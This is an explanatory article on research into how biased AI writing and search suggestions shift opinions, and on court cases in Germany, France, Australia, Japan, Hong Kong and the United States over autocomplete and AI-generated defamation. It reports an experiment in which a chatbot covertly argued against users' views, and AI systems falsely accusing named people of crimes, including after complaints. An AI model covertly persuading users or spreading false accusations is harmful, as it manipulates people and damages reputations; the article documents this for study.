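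Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did, so the act of writing seems to matter as well as the content. But Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale even when people did not accept the suggested text. If that is correct, Miller and Record were right to worry about suggestions that people see and ignore, at least when the suggestions are whole sentences. Search suggestions are much shorter, and *When Stereotypes GTG* cites earlier work in which longer suggestions influenced opinions more.

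### Whether warnings help

Warnings did not prevent the shift in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, whether people read them before or after writing. But they did reduce the effect of biased search rankings in an experiment reported in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017). The rankings shifted voting preferences by 39.0% without a warning, 22.1% with one and 13.8% with a more detailed one. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection in conversations with persuasive AI systems.

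The difference may be because people warned about search results or a persuasive chatbot have something outside themselves to distrust. They can scroll further down the page or discount the next argument. Someone who has accepted half a sentence and finished it in their own words has nothing so obvious to distrust. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the settings directly, and the warnings also differed. Still, correcting a biased writing assistant's suggestions is safer than relying on a notice to remove their influence.

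### How long the effects last

The voting experiment measured people's preferences after at most 15 minutes of reading. Jakesch and colleagues also measured opinions in the same session. They did not test whether the shift persisted and thought it was probably temporary. People forget, talk to friends and read other views, so an effect measured minutes later may have largely faded by the following month.

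A much longer experiment found a much smaller effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

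The covert figure is about a sixth of the shift that Jakesch and colleagues found after one short writing task. The two results can both be right. The writing task made everyone think about the chosen topic for several minutes, while the chatbot could argue about economic policy only when users brought it up, and most people don't consult a chatbot for that. Chatbot users also read its arguments, whereas the writers helped compose theirs. The eight-week experiment does undermine the assumption that an effect in one session will build up with ordinary use. Epstein, Newland and Tang found in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produced increasingly large shifts, but they used simulated platforms that put the content in front of people each time.

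The result for the open conversation fits other research. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, largely because they could supply more information faster. A search suggestion of four or five words can supply almost no information. Deliberate advocacy also appears to matter. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for one side changed people's opinions, but their ordinary informational answers had no detectable effect.

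Some persuasion by AI lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the same fraction held for the writing assistants, which is only a guess, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations would shrink to less than 0.1 in a month. No comparable study has followed up on search suggestions, so the claim that they change beliefs for weeks or months still rests on arguments like Miller and Record's.

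A short-lived effect can still cause some kinds of harm, though. Someone who picks the suggestion "garlic [cures cancer]" may turn down a treatment that same week, before the effect fades.

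## When have courts held search companies responsible for suggestions?

People have sued over suggestions mainly because search engines put accusations next to their names. In most legal systems, it is enough that the words would make ordinary readers think less of the person named, who does not have to prove that anyone believed the accusation for months.

Courts in Germany and Australia have held Google responsible for autocomplete suggestions, mainly when it knew about them and didn't remove them. France's highest court declined to do so, courts in Milan and Tokyo have ruled both for and against the company, and suits in the United States have failed. The judges disagreed about how people read a list of suggestions, but they also applied different laws.

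### Whose statement is a suggestion?

Google usually defends itself by arguing that the list only reports what other people have searched for. If so, "(name) [fraud]" means only that some people typed those words, which is true.

The Court of Milan rejected this defence on 24 March 2011. Google had suggested *truffa* (fraud) and *truffatore* (swindler) alongside the name of an entrepreneur who taught personal finance. According to IAPP's *Italy* (2011), his lawyer argued that Google could control the suggestions and should have filtered them in advance. Italian law protects internet companies that merely store information supplied by others. *Defamatory suggestions* (Liguori and De Santis, 2011) explains that the court found this protection did not apply because Google had created the suggestions itself. The judge ordered Google to change the feature and pay €3,800 in costs and damages, according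 to Computerworld's *Google guilty of defamation, Italian court rules* (2011).

Two years and one day later, the same court found Google not liable in a similar case. Bellezza and De Santis (2013), in *Google not liable for Autocomplete and Related Searches results, Italian court rules*, call this a completely different approach. German courts also sided with Google at first. The trade magazine Website Boosting reported that the Munich appeal court dismissed a claim in September 2011 over the suggestions "Betrug" (fraud) and "Abzocke" (rip-off), because the court thought a fully automatic process was only repeating other people's searches.

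Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) changed the German position on 14 May 2013. The BGH's *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013) concerned a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and its founder, whom the court called R.S. In May 2010, R.S. found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had no connection with Scientology, that he had never committed fraud or been investigated for it, and that no search results linked him to either.

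The Cologne appeal court had accepted Google's defence. Its judges considered themselves average search engine users, so they saw no need for an expert survey of how the public reads suggestions. In their view, users would understand the list to mean only that others had searched for these words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages. The BGH disagreed and worked through the case in four steps.

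The BGH held that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with what they have typed, or at least think it may. Google designs the list to be useful, and it ranks common searches highly because they have often helped later users. A user who sees "R.S. [betrug]" will therefore take it to mean that there is some factual link between the man and fraud. Few users could define fraud as a lawyer would, but the court held that this did not matter because they would at least understand the suggestion to mean that he had cheated someone in a blameworthy way.

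Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's program had analysed what users typed, formed the word pairs and offered them to the public. Google therefore could not rely on the German rules that limited liability for companies that store or pass on other people's information.

A harmful suggestion is not automatically unlawful in Germany. The court had to weigh R.S.'s right to protect his reputation against Google's freedom of expression and freedom to do business, and it also considered the benefit to users. R.S.'s right prevailed because the court had to assume at this stage of the case that the suggestions were false, and nobody has to put up with false statements of fact.

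The BGH held that building autocomplete was lawful and that Google could be blamed only for failing to take adequate precautions. The court did not require Google to check every suggestion in advance, because that would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. It thought, however, that filters might be necessary for some subjects, such as child sexual abuse material. In principle, Google's duty to check begins when it learns of a violation. Once someone points out an unlawful suggestion, Google must also prevent such violations in future.

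The BGH sent the case back to Cologne, where the appeal court applied the new rule in April 2014. Raab (2014) reports in *Google Obliged to Delete "Autocomplete" Entries* that the two suggestions led to different results. R.S. had asked Google on 4 May 2010 to delete "Scientology". Google replied nine days later that software produced the suggestions automatically and that it could not meet individual requests. The court granted an injunction against that suggestion but not against "Betrug", because Google had removed "Betrug" quickly, although an accusation of fraud is probably the more damaging of the two. R.S. received no compensation, because the judges did not consider Google seriously at fault.

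Google's spokesman in Germany, Kay Oberbeck, told the broadcaster DW that the company did not understand why it should be responsible for its users' search terms. The BGH's case for attributing the suggestions to Google is convincing, since users supply the searches but Google chooses which ones to show to strangers. Its interpretation of what the suggestions mean is more open to doubt, because the court relied on its own view of what users expect and cited no evidence. The Cologne judges had done the same and reached the opposite conclusion.

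If the BGH was right that users take a suggestion as a sign of a real connection, their trust is partly misplaced, since a search may be common only because many people wanted to check a rumour. This strengthens the case for removing suggestions that come from rumours.

### France, Austria and Japan

A month after the BGH's ruling, France's highest civil court decided in Google's favour. In December 2010, a bailiff had recorded that typing "Lyonnaise de g" brought up "lyonnaise de garantie [escroc]", or "crook", as the third of three suggestions, according to the first-instance judgment published by Legalis. Lyonnaise de Garantie had already sent Google several formal demands without success, according to the law firm Lexing. The Paris appeal court had ordered Google to remove the suggestion and pay one euro in damages. It reasoned that Google could sort suggestions, since it already excluded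 pornographic, violent and hateful ones, and that people had designed the algorithms.

The Cour de cassation (2013) quashed that judgment on 19 June. It described autocomplete as purely automatic in its operation and random in its results. It concluded that Google therefore did not intend to make the statement, or to give the words any meaning beyond their appearing side by side as a search aid.

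"Random" is a poor description of a list that depends largely on how often people have searched for each query. Google could not have predicted this particular insult, but it had chosen a method that would predictably produce insults whenever enough people searched for them. The court's reasoning about intention was stronger. Lyonnaise de Garantie had sued for public insult under France's press law of 1881, and the court treated an insult as something a speaker means to express. R.S., by contrast, had asked for an order to stop a violation, which German law grants whether or not the other side is at fault. A French claimant who sued on a different legal basis might have done better.

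Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (2016), agreed with the BGH that suggestions are the search company's own content, and held that the company is responsible for the algorithm it developed. Austria's legal protections for companies that merely transmit information or run search engines therefore do not cover suggestions.

In Japan, a man complained that Google's autocomplete suggestions linked his name to crimes he had not committed. His lawyer said he had lost his job several years earlier because of the suggestions and had been unable to find another, according to The Register's *Google asked to bin autocomplete results for Japanese man's name* (2012). The Tokyo District Court granted a temporary injunction in March 2012, then made a permanent order in April 2013 and awarded him 300,000 yen (about $3,100 at the time). Google did not remove the suggestions after either ruling.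 *Japan court tells Google* (2013), a report by the news agency AFP, adds that the court could not force Google to comply because the company did not run its search functions from Japan. The Tokyo High Court overturned the verdict in January 2014, the news site Japan Subculture reported.

### Can a name and one word defame?

Albert Yeung, the chairman of a Hong Kong entertainment and property group, sued Google over suggestions that included "Albert Yeung triad" and "Yeung Sau Shing Sun Yee On". Triads are Chinese organised crime groups, and Sun Yee On is one of them (OCCRP, *Hong Kong*, 2014). If the suggestions were defamatory, the harm was compositional, since it came from pairing terms like "Albert Yeung" and "triad", which are harmless separately and don't form a sentence together.

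Google tried to stop the case before trial, but in August 2014 a judge ruled that Yeung could sue (Chan, *HK court*, 2014). For that hearing, Google did not dispute that the words were defamatory and argued mainly that it had not published them. The judge, Marlene Ng, restated her reasons that October in *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (2014), the Hong Kong High Court decision that gave Google permission to appeal.

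Google argued that it was a passive tool because it controlled neither what users had searched for nor what was on the web. Ng replied that Google's algorithms measure how popular search terms are, combine them with material from the web and reduce the result to a few keywords, rather than simply passing on all past queries. In Ng's view, this arguably made Google a publisher, "but not necessarily or definitively". Yeung only had to show a good arguable case, so the ruling did not settle whether a suggestion can be defamatory. Ng thought the law was uncertain enough for a higher court to consider.

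Hong Kong law treats anyone who helps to convey a defamatory statement as a publisher, even if they do not know what it says. A secondary publisher can escape liability by proving that it did not know about the statement and had no reasonable grounds to know. The company's knowledge therefore matters in Hong Kong as it does in Germany, but in Hong Kong the company must prove its ignorance, while in Germany the person harmed must notify the company.

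Yeung also had to show that someone had read the suggestions. He could name only people who worked for him and had searched on his instructions. Google pointed to a recent Australian case, *Bleyer v Google*, in which a New South Wales judge had stopped a claim because the claimant could show only three readers and the cost of a trial would be disproportionate. That case concerned search results, mostly short extracts from web pages. Ng treated Yeung's case differently because he was well known and people commonly look up well-known people, so a court could infer that more people had read the suggestions.

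This reasoning works against private individuals. Hardly anyone searches for their names, so they will struggle to prove that strangers saw an accusation. But because there are so few searches, a few malicious ones can put the accusation at the top of the suggestions. The damage could be severe even if the only strangers who saw it were an employer and a landlord.

Milorad Trkulja, who survived a shooting in a Melbourne restaurant in 2004, sued Google, complaining that its image results and autocomplete linked him with the city's criminal underworld. Victoria's Court of Appeal stopped the case as hopeless, partly because it thought reasonable users would understand how a search engine works. In *Trkulja v Google* (2018), the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, unanimously allowed the case to continue. It held that at least some of the material could lead an ordinary reasonable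 person to connect Trkulja with organised crime, and that how well such a person understands search engines could be a matter for evidence at trial. This approach is better than that of the Cologne judges, who relied on their own experience as users.

Trkulja's case also shows why frequent searches are a poor guide to the truth. People may search for a name with "underworld" because they have read that the person was shot and want to know why, so the same suggestion can appear for a victim or a gangster.

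Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, took her claim against Google to trial. Google's results included extracts from web pages that attacked her over her dealings with online psychics, and autocomplete suggested "janice duffy [psychic stalker]". In *Duffy v Google* (2015), the Supreme Court of South Australia found Google liable for material that it had left up after she asked for its removal, and awarded her A$100,000 plus interest. Google lost its appeal in 2017. The award covered both the extracts and the suggestion, so it does not show how much a court would have awarded for the suggestion alone.

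In April 2023, however, the Frankfurt appeal court refused an injunction to a businessman who objected to the suggestion of "bankrott" (bankrupt) after his name. The law journal Computer und Recht noted the decision as *OLG Frankfurt* (2023). The court considered the word too ambiguous to be a definite claim about him, and thought that users would recognise an automatic suggestion and look further. The word also had some basis, because companies in his group had become insolvent.

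The Frankfurt court's view of what users expect is hard to reconcile with that of the BGH, which had held that users do expect a real connection. The facts better explain the different outcomes. R.S. denied any link to fraud or Scientology, and the BGH had to assume that he was right. The businessman in Frankfurt could object only that the word exaggerated or misplaced a real connection. A filter that checks only the query could not distinguish the two cases.

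### Why have suits in the United States failed?

US law gives search companies a defence that German and Australian law does not. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A company can use this defence only if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from another person or organisation.

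The defence still applies after someone complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown person posted messages advertising tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received many angry calls, including death threats, and repeatedly told the company that the messages were fake. A federal appeals court still dismissed his claim. It reasoned that if every complaint created a risk of liability, free speech would suffer, because companies would have a reason to remove whatever anyone complained about, true or false. The BGH, by contrast, held that a company's duty begins when it is notified.

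Google clearly meets the first condition, and a defamation claim over a suggestion would normally meet the second. The third is harder because the law denies protection to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another appeals court held that a flat-sharing website had helped to develop unlawful content by requiring users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The court held that the website was not responsible for what users chose to write in an open comments box. It distinguished requiring those answers from providing neutral tools, such as an ordinary search engine, that help users find what they want.

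Under that test, Google has a good claim to protection for a suggestion copied from the query log, since other people wrote the words and Google only counted and displayed them. Its claim is weaker for a suggestion that software has joined together from fragments. Other people provided both parts of "(name) fraud", but if nobody ever typed the full phrase, no other person provided the accusation.

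*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) concerned a similar problem in search results. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found an extract in Google's results that placed "indecency with a child" just before the name of one of his court cases. The words came from a neighbouring entry on a legal website and had nothing to do with him. He argued that Google had created the false impression by shortening and arranging the text. The appeals court held that this automatic editing did not make Google the author, and that Section 230 protected the company. If other courts extended that reasoning to suggestions, it would protect search companies in many cases of compositional harm, because each part of the text came from someone else.

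Some American claims have failed on grounds other than Section 230. Beverly Stayart argued that Google was using her name to sell advertising by suggesting it together with Levitra, a drug for erectile dysfunction. A federal appeals court rejected her claim in 2013, finding that her earlier lawsuit against Yahoo over similar results had made the phrase a matter of public interest. Courts have seldom had to decide whether Section 230 covers suggestions, so the question is less settled than it might appear from Google's record.

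The SPEECH Act of 2010 also bars US courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against an online service if the judgment conflicts with Section 230. A company with staff and money in Germany will still obey a German court, but a claimant in a country where the company has little presence may be unable to enforce a judgment.

Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. It also does not protect a company from liability for what it writes itself, which has become important now that search engines use language models to write whole answers.

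### Suits over groups, piracy and sex selection

In April 2012 several French anti-racism organisations, including SOS Racisme and the Union of Jewish Students of France, sued Google for suggesting "juif" ("Jewish") after the names of public figures. The two sides settled in June on undisclosed terms, so the court did not rule on whether the suggestions were lawful.

Defamation law would have been a bad fit because "Jewish" is not an insult, and it was true of some of the people concerned. The BGH's reasoning depended on the suggestions being false, so it would not have helped them. The objection was to a pattern of suggesting the label for one celebrity after another, which encouraged users to sort people by ancestry.

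The French music industry succeeded with an argument that did not depend on who wrote the suggestions. Its trade association, SNEP, sued Google in 2010 because autocomplete added "Torrent", "Megaupload" and "Rapidshare", the names of a file-sharing technology and two file-hosting sites, to searches for music. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Google can be ordered to filter words linking to online piracy websites*, two courts rejected the claim because suggesting a website does not itself infringe copyright. The highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the second decision in *Arrêt n° 832 (pourvoi n° 11-20.358)* (2012) and sent the case to another appeal court, in Versailles.

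The court needed to find only that the feature made infringement easier and that removing the words would help prevent it. According to the legal newsletter IRIS, the measure did not have to be fully effective, and Google had been filtering piracy terms from its suggestions since early 2011. A year later, the same chamber of the court ruled in Google's favor in the "crook" case. The two decisions are consistent because copyright law let the judges order a company to take a useful precaution even if it had done nothing unlawful itself, while the law on insult required them to identify someone who had made the insult.

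A ban on particular words is also much easier to apply than a judgment about a person's reputation. Google could add "torrent" to a block list and apply it to every artist at once. This would wrongly suppress some suggestions, since people also use torrents to distribute free software and other lawful files.

India's Supreme Court went further in *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India*. George, a campaigner against the abortion of female foetuses, asked the court in 2008 to enforce a ban on advertising tests that reveal a foetus's sex. In 2016 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo agreed to block material automatically for a list of search terms on the subject. The court told the government to set up an agency to receive complaints, and gave the companies 36 hours to remove what the agency reported.

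These orders covered advertisements and search results as well as suggestions, so a blocked user could not get around them by typing the full query. In 2017 the court clarified that it had not banned people from looking for general information on the subject. The company must still tell lawful searches from unlawful ones. A list of terms cannot do this, because a student writing about India's shortage of girls needs much the same words as a couple looking for a clinic.

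### What did liability after notice fix?

The BGH's rule gave people harmed by a false suggestion a realistic way to have it removed, without requiring Google to judge every pair of name and word in advance. It also gave the company a reason to act quickly. Google avoided an injunction over "Betrug" because it had removed the suggestion promptly, and faced one over "Scientology" because it had refused. In November 2014, a Cologne court issued an interim injunction in another case, over "fraud" and "suspected fraud". Breaking that order could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months in prison, according to LHR, the claimant's law firm.

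A temporary court order can get suggestions removed quickly even if the lawsuit takes years. R.S. obtained one within two weeks of noticing the suggestions, and they disappeared soon after it reached Google's German representative on 27 May 2010. The final decision took almost four more years. The temporary order spared him most of the harm from that delay, but he still had to hire lawyers and go through three levels of court.

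Notifying a search company about a suggestion cannot undo the harm already done. A person may not know about the suggestion until an employer or customer has seen it, and the employer has no reason to mention it. If the Japanese claimant's lawyer was right, the claimant lost his job because of the suggestions years before he obtained a court order.

A complaint also covers only what the complainant has found. If someone is known by three versions of their name and accused with ten different words, there could be 30 harmful pairs of name and accusation, or 60 if the accusation can also come before the name. Yeung's complaint involved more than one version of his name. The BGH required Google to prevent "such" violations in future, which presumably covers close variants, but it did not explain how close. The complainant has to keep checking if the company reads the duty narrowly, but a broad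 reading may suppress suggested searches about a real court case or a different person with the same name.

A company also risks more by leaving a suggestion up than by taking it down. If 100 people complain and 60 of them are right, removing all 100 suggestions protects those 60 but hides 40 suggestions that may be accurate. The other 40 complainants have no reason to object, and users who would have benefited do not know what is missing. Yeung's history shows why this matters. In 1981 a court sentenced him to nine months in prison for attempting to pervert the course of justice, OCCRP reports. That does not prove that he belonged to a triad, but the public has some interest in learning about a powerful businessman's past.

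The BGH has tried to limit this problem for search results. In May 2023 it ruled against a couple in financial services who wanted Google to remove links to critical articles about them. DW's *German court says Google must delist content if proven false* (2023) reports that the people affected must prove that the information is false. Meyer and Rempe (2024), in *Aktuelle Rechtsentwicklungen bei Suchmaschinen im Jahre 2023* ("Current legal developments concerning search engines in 2023"), explain that the falsity must be obvious and that Google does not have to investigate for itself. The court feared that a duty to investigate would lead Google to remove valuable material just to avoid the work.

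The same fear applies to suggestions, but a mistaken removal does less damage because the underlying pages remain available. It would therefore be reasonable to require less proof to suppress a suggestion than to remove a search result, although this would also make it easier for a guilty person to get accurate suggestions removed.

The claimants in these cases were mostly businesses, business owners and people willing to spend years in court. Someone who has little money or speaks the country's language poorly is less likely to find the right form, gather evidence and threaten a lawsuit. Online forms make it easier to complain, but the threat of a lawsuit is what makes refusing a complaint expensive for the company.

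Many harmful suggestions have no obvious complainant. "Girls are [bad at math]" names nobody, so in most countries no individual could sue for defamation. The French anti-racism organisations could act over "juif" only because they had the resources and a law to rely on. A parent upset by "why do teens [commit suicide]" has suffered no damage to their reputation, and neither has a patient who picks "garlic [cures cancer]" and believes it. Protection from such suggestions has depended mainly on rules that the search companies wrote for themselves.

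## Do courts treat text written by a language model the same way?

German courts have begun to treat text written by a language model more strictly than autocomplete. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly responsible for an AI Overview and declined to apply the limits that the BGH had set for autocomplete in 2013. American courts have not settled on a general rule. They have applied ordinary defamation law case by case, and Section 230, the defence that usually protects search companies there, has hardly come up.

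### A suggested question and a false answer

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested that word after the shop's name. The AI Overview above the results began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and gave advice on resisting demands for payment. Six days later the same search produced a differently worded answer that also began with "Yes" and added the claim that the publisher billed people for "premium gold packages" after telephone calls that many of them could not remember.

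The Overviews had confused the publisher with other companies. In LG München I (2026), the Munich Regional Court found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies or accused it of often changing its name. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher. This was compositional harm on a larger scale than "(name) [fraud]". The warning could have been entirely accurate and harmed the publisher only once the software attached it to the wrong name.

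The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, so they complained again there. On 10 February the search still brought up a similar answer. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the court granted most of the interim injunction that the publisher and a subsidiary had requested. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. Google had pointed to bad reviews from customers who had paid for subscriptions and not received them, but the court replied that reviews by unknown people do not prove that their claims are true. It also noted that the reviewers' complaints about poor service did not go as far as the Overview's claim that the publisher lured people into subscriptions without their knowledge.

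The court refused two of the requests. The first was to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to excuse the publisher from proving it false, which the publisher had not done. The second was to ban the statement that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means. The court could not find those words in either Overview, which is odd because the first Overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends by warning of a known scam that sells subscriptions that way.

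### Why the rule for suggestions did not apply

Google argued that it was still only running a search engine. In 2018 the BGH had held that a search engine must act on other people's web pages only after someone alerts it to a violation that is clear at first glance. Google said the publisher's letter had not shown such a violation.

The Munich court found that the reasons for the 2018 rule did not apply to Overviews. The BGH had protected search engines because they cannot investigate pages written by strangers, and because people could not use the internet without them. Google can check an Overview by comparing it with the pages it draws on, without contacting the people who wrote them. People can also search well without Overviews, since the list of links is still there.

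The 2013 autocomplete ruling was a closer precedent, because the BGH had already decided that suggestions were Google's own content. The Munich court said the same of an Overview but differed on the consequences. The BGH had required checks only after a complaint, to keep autocomplete workable. The Munich court thought that an Overview went well beyond a suggestion, because it gives an answer, while autocomplete only suggests a question. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but they offered no evidence.

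The court broke only partly with the autocomplete ruling. It conceded that Google might have to check an Overview only after a complaint, but pointed out that Google had received two. The publisher would therefore also have won under a notice rule, as long as the rule was not limited to obvious violations, which is the limit the court most clearly rejected. The court also left open whether Google would owe damages for an Overview that nobody had complained about, because an injunction does not depend on fault.

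The court also argued that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, the publisher might have nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the accusation. But much the same is true of autocomplete. Someone accused by a suggestion cannot sue thousands of anonymous searchers, and the BGH still limited Google's duty in that case.

The court also gave the Overview less free-speech protection than it would have given a person's opinion. It reasoned that an algorithm had produced the text and that the text expressed nobody's conviction, so it was mainly part of Google's business. A newspaper columnist who called the publisher dubious would have had a stronger defence, although the false facts behind the opinion would have weakened that defence too.

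*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google had told Reuters it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". The injunction is interim, and a regional court's reasoning does not bind other German courts. However, in September 2025 a Hamburg court had already ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from falsely saying that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers.

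### Did somebody else provide the words?

An American court would first have to decide whether Section 230 applies, since it covers only information that somebody else provided. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that it therefore doesn't protect most text written by a language model. He reasoned that a model can assemble a new false accusation from words in its training text, and that a human author who did the same with other people's words would get no protection either. He still held that view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

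*Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in 2023, concerned a Bing summary that confused two men with similar names. It described Jeffery Battle, a businessman who calls himself the Aerospace Professor, and then continued with "However" and the prison sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a different man who had admitted conspiring to wage war against the United States. The facts about each man came from other people, but Microsoft's software added the "However" that made them seem to be the same person. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024, so no judge ruled on it.

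Some lawyers disagree with Volokh. Jess Miers, who then worked for a technology trade group, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should cover ChatGPT because it writes nothing until a user prompts it and draws on text by other people. If courts accepted the first reason, users would be responsible for answers they did not know. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley took a position between the two in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They thought protection would depend on how a system works, and that a program that extracts passages from other people's pages would be more likely to qualify than one that composes new text.

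An AI Overview can copy existing text or produce new text. If it copied a false sentence from a web page, Google could reasonably compare it with the extract in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, where the court held that automatic editing did not make Google the author. The Munich Overview would be much harder to defend this way, because no other page contained the accusation.

AI companies have mostly not asked courts to decide whether Section 230 protects text written by a language model. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI's early motion to dismiss the best-known American case argued instead that the reader did not take ChatGPT's answer as defamatory, that the answer was not a publication, and that the claimant could not prove the required fault. Google did not rely on Section 230 either when it moved to dismiss a similar case in Delaware. Perhaps both companies did not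 want to risk a ruling that would apply to all their products.

### Why did OpenAI win *Walters*?

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

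Her first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began, AEI notes. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and within 90 minutes he established that this answer was made up.

The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. American law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private individual usually has to prove at least negligence. Cason treated Walters as a public figure but found that he could not have proved negligence either. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make false statements. The judge replied that this would make the company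 liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters had not shown what a more careful company would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts "industry-leading".

Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman considers the claim so weak that later courts can learn only a little from it. He also thinks it is hard to judge OpenAI by its industry's standards, because a company that size largely sets them. For a comparison with autocomplete, the larger limitation is that nobody had told OpenAI about the false statement before Riehl saw it. *Walters* therefore doesn't settle how courts should treat a company whose model repeats an accusation after the company has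 received a complaint about it.

### When the model repeats itself after a complaint

A language model has no beliefs that a court could examine, so an American claimant has to prove what people at the company knew. The most obvious way for those people to learn of a false statement is through a complaint. Volokh thinks a company could be liable, even to a public figure, if someone alerts it that its software regularly makes a specific false statement and it does not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it. He repeated this view in a Reason post on the Munich case, *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*. He also thinks private individuals should be able to recover proven losses if the company designed its product negligently. *Large Libel Models?* gives the example of software that invents quotations when the company could have had it check whether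 they exist.

This would bring American law closer to the BGH's rule on suggestions. It also departs sharply from *Zeran v. America Online*, in which Section 230 protected the company despite repeated complaints.

The activist and film-maker Robby Starbuck relies on this kind of notice in his suit against Google. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that he had already sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and that Meta settled by hiring him as an adviser on political bias. He says he first complained publicly to Google in December 2023, when its chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him that day. In February 2024 she told him she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

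Starbuck's lawsuit concerns 22 statements by Google's AI products, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations that he committed sexual assault, stalked an ex-wife who does not exist, and shot a man in the leg. Google's legal department had received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August, before any of these statements.

Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. Google had argued that Starbuck did not identify who read the statements, show actual malice, or properly allege any harm. For the purposes of its motion, Google accepted that text from an AI system can be defamatory. Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and ask only whether he could possibly win, so the decision is weak evidence of whether he will.

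Starbuck says that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the same software that he accused of constant lying. The objection is a good one, because a chatbot ordinarily has no record of what it has told other users and can make up a figure as easily as it can make up a crime. Adams nevertheless held that she could not rule the figure out before the parties had exchanged evidence. She took the same approach to another alleged statement by the AI, that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm political opponents of Google's executives.

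The letters are more promising evidence, but the court had not seen them. Adams thought it possible that they identified the same statements and reached the people responsible, who could have acted but didn't. Starbuck will have to prove all of this. If the letters complained about assault allegations, they might show that Google knew those were false, but they would hardly show that it knew about a shooting its software first described two months later. Google could argue that it had no way to predict what its software would invent next, and Starbuck could reply that a company that keeps receiving complaints about one person should do more than wait for another.

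James Keene's case tests this more directly, because he says a particular falsehood reappeared. While in prison for drug dealing, Keene helped the FBI investigate Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Apple TV dramatised the story in *Black Bird*. According to his complaint, Google's software stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited Wikipedia, which contained no such claim. The software had probably confused him with Hall.

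Keene complained on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June 2025, and says that Google apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI. In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, allowed part of the case to go ahead. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), it alleges that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after he first complained, an AI Overview again stated that he was serving life without parole. Later Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

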